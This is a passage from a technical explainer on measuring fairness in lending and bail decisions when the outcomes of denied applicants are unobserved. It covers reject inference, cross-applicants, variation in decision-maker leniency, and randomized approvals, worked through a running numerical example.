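The formula holds because both rates have the same numerator, the approved applicants who repaid. The denominator is f for the estimated rate and f − r e, the true base rate, for the true rate.

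A comparison of groups can therefore show whether a gap exists even when the errors are large. If r e / f is the same in both groups, the estimate shrinks both rates by the same proportion, so the estimated gap is zero exactly when the true gap is zero. If a lender denies many more people in one group, the prediction error must be smaller in that group for r e / f to be equal.

Valdrighi and colleagues also give conditions that guarantee a small true gap. To be sure that the true gap is at most 5 points, an auditor in this example would need both the estimated gap and the difference between the two values of r e / f to be at most 2.1 points. The difference is 3.0 points, so the guarantee does not apply. A system that adjusts its approvals to shrink the estimated gap may do so by exploiting the prediction errors, without shrinking the true gap.

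Nobody observes e directly. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from people whom any earlier version of the lending policy approved, weighted to resemble the people whom the current version denies. This uses more data than the latest loans alone, but it still requires that approvals depended only on recorded information. In the running example, the predictions match the approved applicants' outcomes exactly in every band, so the estimated error would be zero for both groups, while the true errors are 43 and 20 points.

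Whether the assumption is reasonable therefore depends on how the lender makes decisions. *Fighting Sampling Bias* considers it plausible for a lender that always follows a scorecard and documents every change to it. The assumption fails if staff override the scorecard for reasons that aren't in the data, for instance by refusing applicants with a court judgment for debt. It can also fail if a privacy law or a change of data supplier removes a characteristic that an earlier scorecard used. The assumption is much more plausible for an automated lender that keeps every input than for the lender in the running example.

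The files of approved and denied applicants also have to contain the same measurements, and Mansouri found that LendingClub's do not. For 337,277 applications that it rejected in 2012, the file gives the applicant's credit score and the amount requested. For loans, the file gives the score only as an interval, and the amount may be smaller than the applicant requested because the credit department reduced it. An approved and a denied applicant with the same entries may therefore have had different scores or requested different amounts.

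### Counterfactual equalized odds

In child welfare, medicine or education, everyone has a recorded outcome, but it partly reflects help that some people received, as in the tutoring example. Coston and colleagues (2020) define **counterfactual equalized odds** for such settings. A tool satisfies this criterion if it flags the same share of every group among people who would have the bad outcome without intervention, and likewise among people who would not. In lending, the baseline is granting the loan instead of not intervening, so the criterion becomes equalized odds over all applicants.

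Coston and colleagues prove that a tool with equal error rates on the recorded outcomes also has equal counterfactual error rates only if a particular balance between the groups holds. This balance holds, for example, if group membership is unrelated to recorded outcomes, outcomes with and without help, the tool's predictions and who gets help. Otherwise, several differences would have to cancel by coincidence. The researchers see no reason to expect that, especially where one group is more likely to receive help at the same level of need.

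In a simulation of 100,000 people, two groups have identical risks, and help cuts anyone's risk of the bad outcome by 90%, but 71% of one group receives help and only 40% of the other. The starting risk scores are fair by the counterfactual standard, since in both groups people who would have the bad outcome without help score 0.50 on average and people who would not score 0.33. Adjusting the scores to equalize error rates on recorded outcomes creates a gap that hurts the group already getting less help. In that group, people who need help now score 0.36 on average, compared with 0.42 in the other group, and people who do not need it score 0.34, compared with 0.30.

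Coston and colleagues did not repeat this adjustment on real data, because the error rates in their child-welfare records were already balanced by race. They used the records, which covered over 30,000 calls to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to compare methods of evaluation. One model predicted whether a family would be reported again within six months under past practice, and the other predicted whether it would be reported again if nobody investigated. The first model looked better when judged on recorded outcomes, and the two looked equal when judged only on uninvestigated calls. The second model looked better under the doubly robust evaluation, which also showed its predictions to be equally accurate on average for Black and white families, whereas the evaluation on recorded outcomes had suggested a racial bias.

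No one knows what would have happened without the investigations, so Coston and colleagues looked for an independent check. They used the cases in which social workers later removed a child from the home, presumably among the most dangerous. If each model selected half of all calls, the first would miss nearly 50% of these cases and the second 27%. This supports the doubly robust ranking of the two models but doesn't show how accurately the method measures a gap between groups.

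Mishler and colleagues built a correction that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds. It uses the linear program that Hardt and colleagues proposed, but replaces the known rates with doubly robust estimates. They tested it on 5,278 defendants in the COMPAS data. Among defendants who would not reoffend if released, the original scores wrongly rated 43% of Black defendants and 24% of white defendants as high risk. Among those who would reoffend, the scores wrongly rated 30% of Black defendants and 53% of white defendants as low risk. The correction changed 9% of the scores, reduced both racial gaps to 5 percentage points or less, and raised the overall error rate from 36% to 39%.

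Those estimates assume selection on recorded information, and they describe each defendant only by sex, age, number of prior crimes and seriousness of the charge. Judges see far more. Mishler and colleagues present the result as an illustration of their method and draw no strong conclusions about COMPAS.

Their test on the hotline data showed a different weakness, which is that the corrected tool can treat the groups equally and still be useless for choosing which calls to investigate. They required the error rates for Black and white families to be within a point of each other and varied how heavily each kind of mistake counted. When a needless investigation counted more than 1.5 times as much as a missed case, the tool flagged almost nobody. When a missed case counted more than twice as much as a needless investigation, it flagged everyone.

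### Searching among equally accurate models

A lender with estimated outcomes can also look for a fairer model before correcting its current one, because many models predict about equally well overall but treat individuals differently. The lender sets the largest loss of accuracy it will accept, for example 1% relative to its present score, and the algorithm from a 2021 study by Coston and colleagues finds the model with the smallest gap between groups within that limit. The algorithm penalizes exceeding the limit and repeatedly retrains on reweighted data, raising the penalty when a model is too inaccurate and lowering it when a model is within the limit. The result is a mixture of at most two models, and the lender picks between them at random for each applicant.

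The paper compares two ways to fill in the missing outcomes. One keeps the recorded outcome for funded loans and uses predictions for the rest. The other uses predictions for everyone, which reduces the effect of chance in individual borrowers' outcomes. For equal opportunity, the algorithm weights each applicant by the predicted probability of repayment, as in the plug-in formula.

On the Australian loan applications, both versions reduced the gap in average predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions, with accuracy close to that of the unadjusted models. Their gaps were also smaller than those of a reweighting method. One model trained only on funded loans had an even smaller gap, but it ranked applicants less accurately. The simulated outcomes assume selection on recorded information, so the experiment shows only that the search works when that assumption is true. It measured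 average predicted risk, which corresponds to demographic parity, and did not measure true positive rates.

An auditor can use the same search to check whether a less discriminatory model was available. Coston and colleagues looked at simple models, based on age and number of prior offences, whose training error was within 1% of that of COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants scored on average 4.4 to 11.7 points higher than white defendants in these models, and 17.4 points higher in COMPAS. So a score about as accurate as COMPAS could have had a much smaller gap, though no model within the error limit had a gap of zero. The data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, and the audit does not correct for this, so it is an approved-only calculation.

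### Tests on loans approved at random

Checking reject inference requires outcomes for people a lender would normally have denied. Most studies test on previously accepted applicants, which *Fighting Sampling Bias* calls misleading because the test data were selected in the same way as the training data. Its own data avoid this problem by including 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain that the online lender Monedo approved at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted in the normal way.

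The study trained credit scores on 39,579 accepted applicants, with different corrections that used 18,047 denied applicants, and tested each score on the random sample. A higher AUC means the score ranks borrowers better. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepted only its safest applicants, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| How the study treated denied applicants | AUC | Bad loans among the safest |
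|---|---|---|
| **Ignored them** | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| **Counted them all as bad** | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| **Hard cut-off augmentation** | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| **Parceling** | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| **Reweighting** | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| **Bias-aware self-learning** | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The traditional methods barely differ from ignoring the denied applicants, and counting them all as bad makes the results noticeably worse. The study's own method, bias-aware self-learning, gave the best result. It discards denied applicants who look very unlike or very like the accepted ones, labels only those for whom a simple model makes confident predictions, and repeats until performance stops improving. Even this reduced bad loans by less than two percentage points, and the study concludes that reject inference has modest potential for training. Three of the five authors worked for Monedo during the research, and the study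 was testing its own method, so a check on another lender's data would be useful.

The study's other experiment is more useful to an auditor. It tested how well each method predicts a score's performance among all applicants without seeing the random sample. Using accepted applicants alone gave an AUC that was typically off by 0.12, and reweighting was no better, at 0.13. Doubly robust estimation can't produce an AUC, and its estimates of the share of bad loans among the safest applicants were off by 11.7 percentage points, compared with 3.6 when using accepted applicants alone.

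The study's most accurate method, Bayesian evaluation, fills in each denied applicant's outcome at random according to the lender's existing score, computes the measure, and averages over many repetitions. It estimated AUC to within 0.01 and the share of bad loans to within 1.3 percentage points. The method is extrapolation with random outcomes, so a simple approach beat more sophisticated ones on real loans.

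That ranking may not hold elsewhere. The Monedo data have 2,409 characteristics per applicant, which makes the chance of approval hard to model, and the study had to adapt the doubly robust method to credit data. Monedo's approvals were also fully automated, so they probably depended almost entirely on recorded information. The study does not report results by group. A method can estimate overall accuracy well and still get the difference between two groups' true positive rates wrong if its errors are larger for one group.

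### Methods that allow for unrecorded information

Two families of methods try to avoid assuming that approval depends only on recorded information. One is the Heckman model, which estimates an equation for approval and an equation for repayment together. It adjusts the predicted repayment of denied applicants using the correlation between the parts of approval and repayment that the recorded data don't explain. On Monedo's data, it gave almost the same results as ignoring denied applicants. Simulations in *Fighting Sampling Bias* replaced a growing share of scorecard decisions with decisions based on a hidden characteristic. The Heckman model did badly when few decisions were of this kind, and it beat self-learning only when their share was above 20%.

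The other family relies on a **shadow variable**, a recorded fact that helps predict repayment but is unrelated to approval among people with the same outcome and the same other data. Suppose 80% of the borrowers in group A who repaid have a savings account, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. If savings accounts played no part in approval, the same percentages should apply to the people the lender denied. If 700 of the group's 1,000 applicants have an account, the group must contain 750 people who would repay and 250 who would default, since 80% of 750 plus 40% of 250 is 700. The true positive rate is then 630 / 750, or 84%, which is correct even though the officers used unrecorded information.

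The method is unreliable when the variable is only weakly related to the outcome. If the percentages were 62% and 58% instead of 80% and 40%, an error of one point in the share of applicants with an account would move the estimated base rate by 25 points. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) analyzes how a weak variable affects the estimates. The method's weights can also lose most of the information in the data. In one simulated setting, two million records carried as much information as about 96,000 equally weighted ones.

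Bücker also reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger dataset, and found no usable shadow variable in either. Lenders base approvals on characteristics that predict repayment, so a characteristic informative enough to serve as a shadow variable has probably influenced approval. The savings account in the example would probably fail because a lender that asked about it would have favoured applicants who had one.

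## Outcomes observed through other lenders and other decision-makers

An applicant denied by one lender may get the same loan from another. She may also have a credit card or a car loan, and a credit bureau will have her payment history. At the lender that denied her, a more lenient loan officer may be approving similar applicants. All three produce records of actual repayment, which an auditor can use without assuming that the lender's file contains everything its officers knew.

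### People who apply to several lenders

American mortgage records make such a check possible on a national scale. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, lenders must report most of the applications they receive, with the applicant's race and the decision. These reports don't cover repayment, so Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, matched them to the records of companies that collect mortgage payments, using each loan's date, amount, ZIP code and type. They counted borrowers as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind within two years.

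They then looked for **cross-applicants**, people who file nearly identical applications with several lenders. If one lender denies a cross-applicant and another gives her the loan, whether she repays it shows whether she would have repaid the first lender, provided the two loans are alike. The reports don't identify people, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to group applications that are almost the same in every recorded respect.

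To check the groups, they used the fact that nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same property. Suppose that 100 groups each contain two approved applications. If each group were two strangers, perhaps 80 of them would show two loans. If only 6 do, then about 6 in 80, or 7.5%, of the groups are pairs of strangers, so more than 92% represent one person. A companion paper, *Precision Without Labels* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and Shin, 2025), uses this idea to derive a lower bound on accuracy that needs no hand-checked examples.

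With these groups, Elzayn and colleagues compute two measures for people who applied more than once and took out a loan:

- **Equality of opportunity:** among those who repaid, the share whom at least one lender had denied should be the same for every race.
- **Equality of goodwill:** among those who defaulted, the share whom every lender had approved should be the same for every race.

Together, the two measures are their version of equalized odds. For loans made from 2018 to 2021, lenders approved every application from around 15% of both Black and white defaulters. Among people who repaid, Black cross-applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white ones to have had every application approved. The approval records of Black borrowers who repaid were much closer to those of white borrowers who defaulted than to those of white borrowers who repaid. Both gaps shrank over the period,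 and the gap among defaulters had nearly vanished by 2019.

This is direct evidence, from real repayments, that creditworthy Black applicants received more denials. It doesn't give the gap in true positive rates, because it covers so few of the creditworthy applicants whom equal opportunity compares. In Kallus and Zhou's notation, the condition E has become "filed at least two nearly identical applications and took out a loan". That excludes the worst cases, creditworthy people whom every lender denied. It also excludes anyone who gave up after one denial, and it can miss people who asked for a smaller loan the second time, because the algorithm may not link their two applications. Elzayn and colleagues can estimate how many of their groups of linked applications are genuine, but not what fraction of all cross-applicants they found.

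The measures also depend on people's reasons for applying twice. Suppose lenders approve 80% of applications from creditworthy people in both groups. Of 100 creditworthy people in each group, 80 get a loan at the first attempt. The other 20 all try a second lender, and 16 succeed. In group A, 20 of the 80 people approved the first time also apply elsewhere to compare offers, and 16 get a second approval. In group B, only 10 do so, and 8 get a second approval. Among cross-applicants with a loan, 16 of 36 in group A (44%) have no denials, compared with 8 of 26 in group B (31%). This 13.7-point gap arises only because more approved applicants in group A compare offers. Differences in why people apply twice could also hide a real gap in approval rates, and the mortgage records don't show those reasons.

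The two-year window for many of these loans included the 2020 pandemic, when default rates rose especially sharply for minority borrowers. Some people the study counts as defaulters would have repaid in an ordinary year.

### Using cross-applicants to audit one lender

An auditor could use cross-applicants more cautiously, to narrow the worst-case bounds for a particular lender. Suppose a regulator traces the people whom the lender in the running example denied. Of the 300 in group A, 150 got a similar loan elsewhere, and 75 of them repaid. Of the 500 in group B, 200 got one, and 150 of them repaid. The regulator doesn't know whether the other 150 in group A and 300 in group B would have repaid.

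| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Denied, repaid another lender** | 75 | 150 |
| **Denied, defaulted with another lender** | 75 | 50 |
| **Denied, still no outcome** | 150 | 300 |
| **Denied who would repay, possible range** | 75 to 225 | 150 to 450 |
| **True positive rate, possible range** | 73.7% to 89.4% | 50% to 75% |

With this information, the gap between the groups is between −1.3 and +39.4 points, compared with between −32.3 and +52.6 without it. The range still includes zero, but only just, and the regulator has assumed nothing about the people who got no loan anywhere. Assuming that they resemble the people who got loans elsewhere would be a mistake, because the other lenders also chose whom to approve and probably took the better risks.

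The calculation assumes that someone who repaid another lender would have repaid this one. Elzayn and colleagues similarly assume that a borrower's chance of default does not depend on which lender makes the loan. This is reasonable for two near-identical mortgages on the same house. It is less reasonable for personal loans, where the second lender may charge a much higher rate and so cause a default that would not have happened with the first. The regulator would then count too few creditworthy people among those the first lender denied, and that lender would look better than it should.

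A lender can't run this audit from its own files. The Philadelphia study used a confidential version of the mortgage data that is available only within the Federal Reserve System and includes exact application dates and, from 2018, credit scores.

### Repayment of other debts

Many denied applicants never get a similar loan, but most adults in the United States have some other debt. A lender could ask a credit bureau whether the people it denied fell behind on anything in the next two years, and use the answer in place of the missing outcome. Hardt and colleagues got their outcomes in roughly this way from the Federal Reserve Board's credit files.

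How someone repays one debt is an imperfect guide to how they would repay another. A person who always pays $40 a month on a credit card may be unable to pay $400 a month on a loan, and someone who lets a store card lapse may never miss a car payment. Counting every missed payment as a failure would also badly overstate how many denied applicants would have defaulted, since default on any account is, by Hardt and colleagues' estimate, far more common than default on a single new loan.

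An auditor can correct for some of this, because the people the lender approved have both outcomes. Say that in group B, 85% of borrowers who repaid the loan also kept up with their other debts, compared with 40% of borrowers who defaulted. Among the 500 people the lender denied, 67% kept up with their other debts. If the same percentages apply to them, and a share q would have repaid the loan, then

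0.85 q + 0.40 (1 − q) = 0.67

which gives q = 60%, or 300 people. That is the number in the completed table, and the true positive rate is 60%. Simply counting the 67% as people who would repay gives 335 people and a rate of 57.3%.

The arithmetic is the same as for a shadow variable, and using other debts avoids one weakness of that method, because the officers could not have seen payments made after their decision. But the loan itself can affect those payments, since approved applicants have an extra bill each month and some will miss a card payment because of it. If 90% of the borrowers who repaid would have kept up with their other debts without the loan, the correct q is 54%, or 270 people, and the true positive rate is 62.5%. A denial can also push someone into more expensive borrowing, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction.

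The relationship between repaying other debts and repaying the loan may also differ between groups, and mortgage data suggest that it does. A credit score largely summarizes how someone has handled earlier debts, yet Elzayn and colleagues found that Black borrowers defaulted on mortgages more often than white borrowers at every score. The pattern was very similar with a machine learning model that used many more inputs, though not race. These figures cover only approved borrowers, so part of the difference could come from how lenders chose among people with the same score. Still, an auditor who assumed that a clean record on other debts meant the same thing in both groups could count too many creditworthy people among the Black applicants a lender denied, and so exaggerate the unfairness. The auditor can avoid this by estimating the percentages separately for each group, as in the calculation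 above for group B, but this requires a reasonable number of defaults in each.

Applicants with no other debts have no stand-in outcome. If they are more common in one group, as they would be if that group had long had less access to credit, the audit leaves out more of the people it should protect. The stand-in may therefore be more useful for setting limits on the missing outcomes, which is how Rambachan and colleagues propose to use credit card default.

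### Officers who differ in leniency

A lender whose staff make the decisions has another source of evidence if it assigns applications to them at random. Suppose the officers in the running example are the strict team, one of three teams, and a rota sends each applicant to a team at random. The other two teams each handled another 1,000 applicants from each group. The table gives the results per 100 applicants sent to each team.

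| | Group A, approved | Group A, repaid | Group B, approved | Group B, repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict team** | 70 | 63 | 50 | 45 |
| **Middle team** | 80 | 68 | 70 | 60 |
| **Lenient team** | 90 | 72 | 90 | 71 |

Because the rota is random, the three teams saw the same mix of people, apart from chance differences. The lenient team's loans therefore show how some of the people the strict team denied would have behaved, including those it denied after an interview that was not recorded in the files.

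*The Selective Labels Problem* uses this variation in a method called **contraction**, which compares a predictive model with human decision-makers. Suppose the lender wants to know whether a model that approves half of group B would choose better than the strict team. The lender takes the 90 people per 100 whom the lenient team approved, ranks them by the model's score and removes the 40 with the lowest scores. The remaining 50 all have recorded outcomes. If 3 of them defaulted, the model did better than the strict team, which also approved 50 and had 5 defaults.

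Contraction treats the 10 people whom the lenient team denied as the first ones the model would deny. If the model would have approved some of them, the test measures the combined decisions of the team and the model, and the model alone might do better or worse. So the method works best when the most lenient decision-makers approve nearly everyone and the few they deny are also the ones the model ranks as riskiest. It can't test a rule that approves more people than the lenient team does, and it uses only the applicants who went to that team.

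In a 2018 study of bail, Kleinberg and others also used the near-random assignment of judges. According to Arnold and colleagues, the study showed that algorithms could reduce racial disparities and be more accurate than the judges.

Contraction also can't establish equal opportunity, because it compares true positive rates within a group but not between groups. In the example, 47 of the model's 50 borrowers repay and 45 of the strict team's do. Both true positive rates divide these counts by the same number, the people in group B who would repay, so the model's rate is 47/45, or about 1.04, times the strict team's, whatever that number is. To compare group A with group B, the lender needs to know how many people would repay in each group.

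### The base rate as the missing number

For past decisions, the lender already knows the numerator of the true positive rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who were approved and repaid. For group B under the strict team, it is 45%. The denominator is the group's base rate, and for the false positive rate it is one minus the base rate. The lender therefore needs only each group's base rate, not which denied applicants would have repaid. This observation is central to *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), which also shows how to estimate the base rate from decision-makers of differing leniency.

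"Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions" uses a hypothetical judge who releases practically every defendant. If defendants were assigned to her at random, the misconduct rate among those she released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, but an auditor can estimate that rate by measuring how the misconduct rate among released defendants changes from strict judges to lenient ones, then extending the trend to a release rate of 100%.

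In group B, the middle team approves 20 more people per 100 than the strict team, and 15 of them repay. The lenient team approves another 20, and 11 of them repay. Fewer of the added borrowers repay at each step because the teams are approving riskier applicants. A smooth curve through the three points implies that about 4 of the 10 people the lenient team rejects would repay. Adding them to the 71 who repay under the lenient team gives a base rate of 75%. In group A, the first 10 additional approvals add 5 good loans and the next 10 add 4, so the last 10 should add 3, which also gives a base rate of 75%.

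| | Group A | Group B | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True positive rate, strict team** | 63 / 75 = 84% | 45 / 75 = 60% | 24 |
| **True positive rate, middle team** | 68 / 75 = 91% | 60 / 75 = 80% | 11 |
| **True positive rate, lenient team** | 72 / 75 = 96% | 71 / 75 = 95% | 1 |
| **False positive rate, strict team** | 7 / 25 = 28% | 5 / 25 = 20% | 8 |

The strict team's figures match the completed table exactly. The methods in the previous section did not produce these figures because, unlike this calculation, they assumed that selection depended only on recorded information. This calculation also gives a separate result for each team, which shows the lender that most of its problem comes from the strict team.

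For a rule that nobody has yet used, the numerator is missing as well. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, show that the auditor then needs two numbers for each group instead of one, the base rate and a measure of how closely the rule's recommendations track who would repay. The lender can estimate the extra numbers in the same way. For the rule that approves only high scorers, who make up 60 of every 100 applicants in group B, the lender looks at high scorers alone and extends the teams' results to full approval. If it estimates that 55 of the 60 would repay, the rule's true positive rate for group B is 55 / 75, or 73%. This matches the figure from the interview example, where estimation from the files gave 67%.

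### Results from New York bail hearings

The 2022 study applied the method to 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges heard between November 2008 and November 2013. Releasing a defendant corresponds to approving a loan, and misconduct before trial corresponds to default. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. The difference was 6.8 percentage points when comparing cases from the same court and period.

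Part of that difference could reflect different risks of misconduct. The researchers estimated the risk for each race by plotting each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extending the trend to full release. They used a straight line, a quadratic curve, and a local linear fit, which gives most weight to the judges with the highest release rates. Their measure of discrimination is a weighted average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, where the weights are the shares of all defendants who would and would not behave. The last column of the table gives this measure. The two columns before it are rougher because they come from dividing the raw release figures by each set of estimated risks.

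| Method of extension | Misconduct if all released, white | Misconduct if all released, Black | True positive gap, points | False positive gap, points | Weighted gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight line** | 33.8% | 40.0% | 7.7 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| **Quadratic** | 31.9% | 39.4% | 6.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| **Local linear** | 34.6% | 43.6% | 3.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Even by the lowest estimate, 62% of the 6.8-point difference comes from judges treating Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct differently. Releasing about 2,609 more Black defendants a year would have closed that gap. By the same estimate, 87% of judges treated Black defendants less favourably, and the gap was larger for stricter judges, as it is for the strict team in the loan example.

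The weighted gap is more certain than the gaps in true and false positive rates that it averages. A small change in an estimated base rate moves the two rates in opposite directions, so the errors partly cancel in the average. Depending on the method, the gap in true positive rates ranges from 4 to 8 points and the gap in false positive rates from 3 to 6. Arnold and colleagues describe their separate estimates as imprecise, though both gaps go against Black defendants under all three methods. The study is therefore good evidence that the judges violated equalized odds, but much weaker evidence of how far they were from equal opportunity alone.

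The researchers also tried the usual approach of adjusting for criminal record and type of charge, which reduced their estimate of discrimination from 4.2 to 3.5 points. They consider the smaller number misleading because a judge may disadvantage Black defendants by giving too much weight to a criminal record.

They then simulated a policymaker who imposes race-specific release quotas on judges. Quotas based on their estimates almost eliminated the gap when applied to all judges. Quotas that equalized release rates left a small gap against white defendants because they did not account for the difference in risk.

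### Is the assignment really random?

This estimate is reliable only if the strict and lenient decision-makers see the same kind of people. Suppose the rota in the loan example were not random, and the lenient team worked in a prosperous town where 85% of group B's applicants would repay. Extrapolating the trend would then give a base rate of about 85%, and the strict team's true positive rate for group B would be estimated at 45 / 85, or 53%, instead of 60%. If group A's applicants were spread evenly across the teams, the estimated gap in true positive rates would be 7 points too large.

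New York's courts are a favourable case. A supervising judge sets the shift schedule, most defendants appear soon after arrest, and neither police nor lawyers can easily predict which judge will be on duty. Arnold and colleagues found only small differences in records and charges between the defendants seen by lenient judges and those seen by stricter ones. A joint test did not reject random assignment, though it came fairly close for Black defendants (p = 0.101).

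Assignment was random only among cases in the same court and period, so the researchers adjusted for place and time. Their adjustment assumes that a judge who is lenient in one courtroom is also lenient in others. When they relaxed this assumption by analysing each borough separately, the results were similar but less precise.

Loan offices seldom assign applicants to officers by rota. Applicants pick a branch, brokers learn which officer to call, and managers pass difficult files to senior staff. A lender would need to show that it uses something like New York's rota, such as a queue that gives each new file to the next free officer.

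The officer must also affect repayment only by saying yes or no. Bail judges nearly meet this condition, since they make a single decision about each defendant and have no later role in the case. Loan officers often set the amount and the interest rate too. If the lenient team approves more people but gives them smaller loans, the smaller loans will reduce defaults, and the trend will overstate the base rate for loans on the strict team's terms.

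### How far can the trend be extended?

The lenient team in the example denied 10 of every 100 applicants, and nothing on file shows whether they would have repaid. Anywhere from none to all of them might have, so group B's base rate is between 71% and 81% and group A's is between 72% and 82%. The strict team's true positive rate is then 55.6% to 63.4% for group B and 76.8% to 87.5% for group A, a gap of 13 to 32 points. The lender has established the direction and rough size of the gap without assuming anything about the 10 denied applicants, which it could not do with worst-case bounds from the strict team's files alone.

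The estimate then depends on the shape of the trend. Arnold and colleagues plot misconduct against the release rate, and a lender can likewise plot repayment among approved applicants against the approval rate. Extending the trend to 100% approval gives group B a base rate of 76.5% with a straight line and 74.5% with a quadratic curve. The strict team's true positive rate is then 58.8% or 60.4%, respectively. The estimates are close because the lenient team's approval rate is already near 100%. If the most lenient team approved only 70%, the lender would have to guess the outcomes of nearly a third of group B.

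In New York, several judges had adjusted release rates near or above 90%. Without extrapolation, the weighted gap is between 2 and 9 points at a release rate of 80% and between 4 and 7 points at 90%. The researchers also calculated that if the misconduct risk of white defendants is 34.6%, that of Black defendants would have to be 51.6% for the weighted gap to be zero. This 17-point difference in risk is nearly twice the largest one they estimated.

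They tested the extrapolation on a quantity they could check, which was misconduct as predicted from each defendant's recorded characteristics. These predictions can be made for detained defendants too, so their true averages are known. They extended the trend in the predictions using released defendants only, and the results were close to the true averages, although the confidence interval for white defendants narrowly missed the true figure. This supports the method for recorded characteristics, but it can't show that the trend in unrecorded characteristics is equally smooth.

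Differences in skill between decision-makers are a subtler threat. The method requires skill to vary smoothly, on average, with leniency, though it does not require every judge to rank defendants in the same order, as many similar studies do. If a lender's most lenient team also had its only staff who were good at judging character, that team would have fewer defaults than an equally lenient team of ordinary skill, and the trend would be misleading.

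One option for applicants whom everyone denies is to assume that the shared judgment is correct. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding to a model's training data the cases on which experts consistently agree, where there is reason to think that the agreement comes from expertise. This may be sensible for training, but it would bias an audit. If we count as defaulters all 10 people whom the lenient team denied, the strict team's true positive rate for group B rises from 60% to 63.4%. If the officers denied some of group B's applicants out of a shared prejudice, this approach would still label those applicants as defaulters.

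Extending a trend also magnifies chance variation. If each team's results came from a random sample of 1,000 applicants, the base rate estimated from the curve through group B's three points would have a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, more than twice that of any single team's figure. Arnold and colleagues dropped judges with fewer than 100 cases and still had hundreds of thousands of decisions. A lender with a few thousand applicants, and fewer still in its smallest group, would often do better to report the bounds.

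### Lenders with a single rule

Arnold and colleagues suggest that their method could also be used in lending. It would suit a lender whose officers decide cases at their own discretion, but not one that sends every application through the same software. An automated rule gives two applicants with the same data the same answer on any day and at any branch, so there is no lenient decision-maker to learn from. Elzayn and colleagues note that mortgage lending has moved towards algorithmic underwriting over the past two decades, so this kind of evidence is becoming scarcer in the market with the best records.

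Automated lenders sometimes change their rules. If a lender lowered its minimum score from 680 to 640 in March, it would learn how people with scores between 640 and 680 repay. But applicants in April may differ from those in February, particularly if brokers heard about the change, and the lender would still have no outcomes below 640. Comparing lenders doesn't help much either, because people choose where to apply, and some may choose a lenient lender because they expect a denial elsewhere. A lender that applies one rule to everyone can make different decisions about similar applicants only by deliberately departing from the rule, for example by approving a random few of the people it would normally deny.

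## Approving some applicants who would have been denied

Suppose the lender in the running example gives loans to a random 10% of the applicants it denied in each group. In group A, 30 denied applicants get loans and 12 repay. In group B, 50 get loans and 30 repay. Each person who gets a loan represents ten denied applicants, so the lender estimates that 120 of A's denied applicants and 300 of B's would have repaid. The estimated true positive rates are then 630 / 750, or 84%, for A and 450 / 750, or 60%, for B, as in the completed table.

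This is inverse-probability weighting again, but the lender knows the weights are right because it set the approval probabilities. Applicants who win the random draw differ from those who lose only by chance, even in what officers heard at interview but didn't record. The estimate therefore needs no assumption about unrecorded information and no data from other lenders or more lenient officers.

A real draw would rarely match the denied applicants so exactly. With 30 winners in group A and 50 in group B, the rough 95% range for the true positive rate is 78% to 90% for A and 55% to 66% for B. The corresponding range for the gap is 16 to 32 points, whereas the lender's files alone were consistent with any gap from −32 to +53. The same loans are less conclusive about false positive rates, where the estimated gap is 8 points and the range is about 0 to 16.

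### What a lottery costs

Of the 80 extra borrowers, 38 default. If a default loses 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns, as in the credit-score case study, the lottery costs the lender about a quarter of its profit on all 2,000 applicants. If a default loses only twice what a repaid loan earns, the lottery costs 4% of that profit. The precision of the estimates depends on the number of random loans, not on the share of applicants who get them. A lender with ten times as many applicants could approve 1% of the people it would have denied and get the same ranges with the same 38 defaults.

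| Who can win a loan | Extra loans | Defaults | Range for the gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 0 | 0 | −32 to +53 |
| **5% of all denied applicants** | 40 | 19 | 13 to 35 |
| **10% of all denied applicants** | 80 | 38 | 16 to 32 |
| **40% of all denied applicants** | 320 | 152 | 20 to 28 |
| **40 denied high scorers in each group** | 80 | 30 | 5 to 40, before allowing for chance |

The range shrinks with the square root of the number of random loans, so halving it takes four times as many loans and defaults.

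In the last row, the lender tries to save money by entering only people it nearly approved. In the interview example, 40% of A's denied high scorers and 85% of B's would repay, so 30 of the 80 winners default instead of 38. But the lender learns nothing about the 400 low scorers it denied. Anywhere from none to all of them might repay, so the true positive rate could be anywhere from 78% to 89% for group A and from 49% to 73% for group B.

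As a compromise, the lender can give low scorers a smaller chance of approval instead of none. If it approves 5% of them at random, each one approved represents 20 low scorers, and one more default among those approved in group B would change that group's estimated true positive rate by 1.6 points.

Lending less to each winner also reduces the cost. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests starting with micro-loans or credit cards with a low limit, and warns that someone who repays a micro-loan on time might still default on a larger one. Suppose 90% of people who would repay the full loan also repay a micro-loan, and so do 50% of those who would default on the full loan. Then 66% of A's winners and 74% of B's repay the micro-loan. A lender that counted everyone who repaid the micro-loan as creditworthy would estimate true positive rates of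 76% and 55%, both too low. To correct these estimates, it would have to offer the full loan to some of the same people.

### Why a fixed cut-off can stay wrong

A lender can use the results of a lottery to improve its rule as well as to audit it. Without lottery approvals, a rule that learns only from its own borrowers may never improve. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) explain how this happens in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*. Suppose the first cut-off is so high that every approved applicant repays. Many learning methods change a rule only when it makes a mistake on the recorded data. Denied applicants have no recorded outcomes, so the records contain no mistakes and the cut-off never moves, however many loans the lender makes under it.

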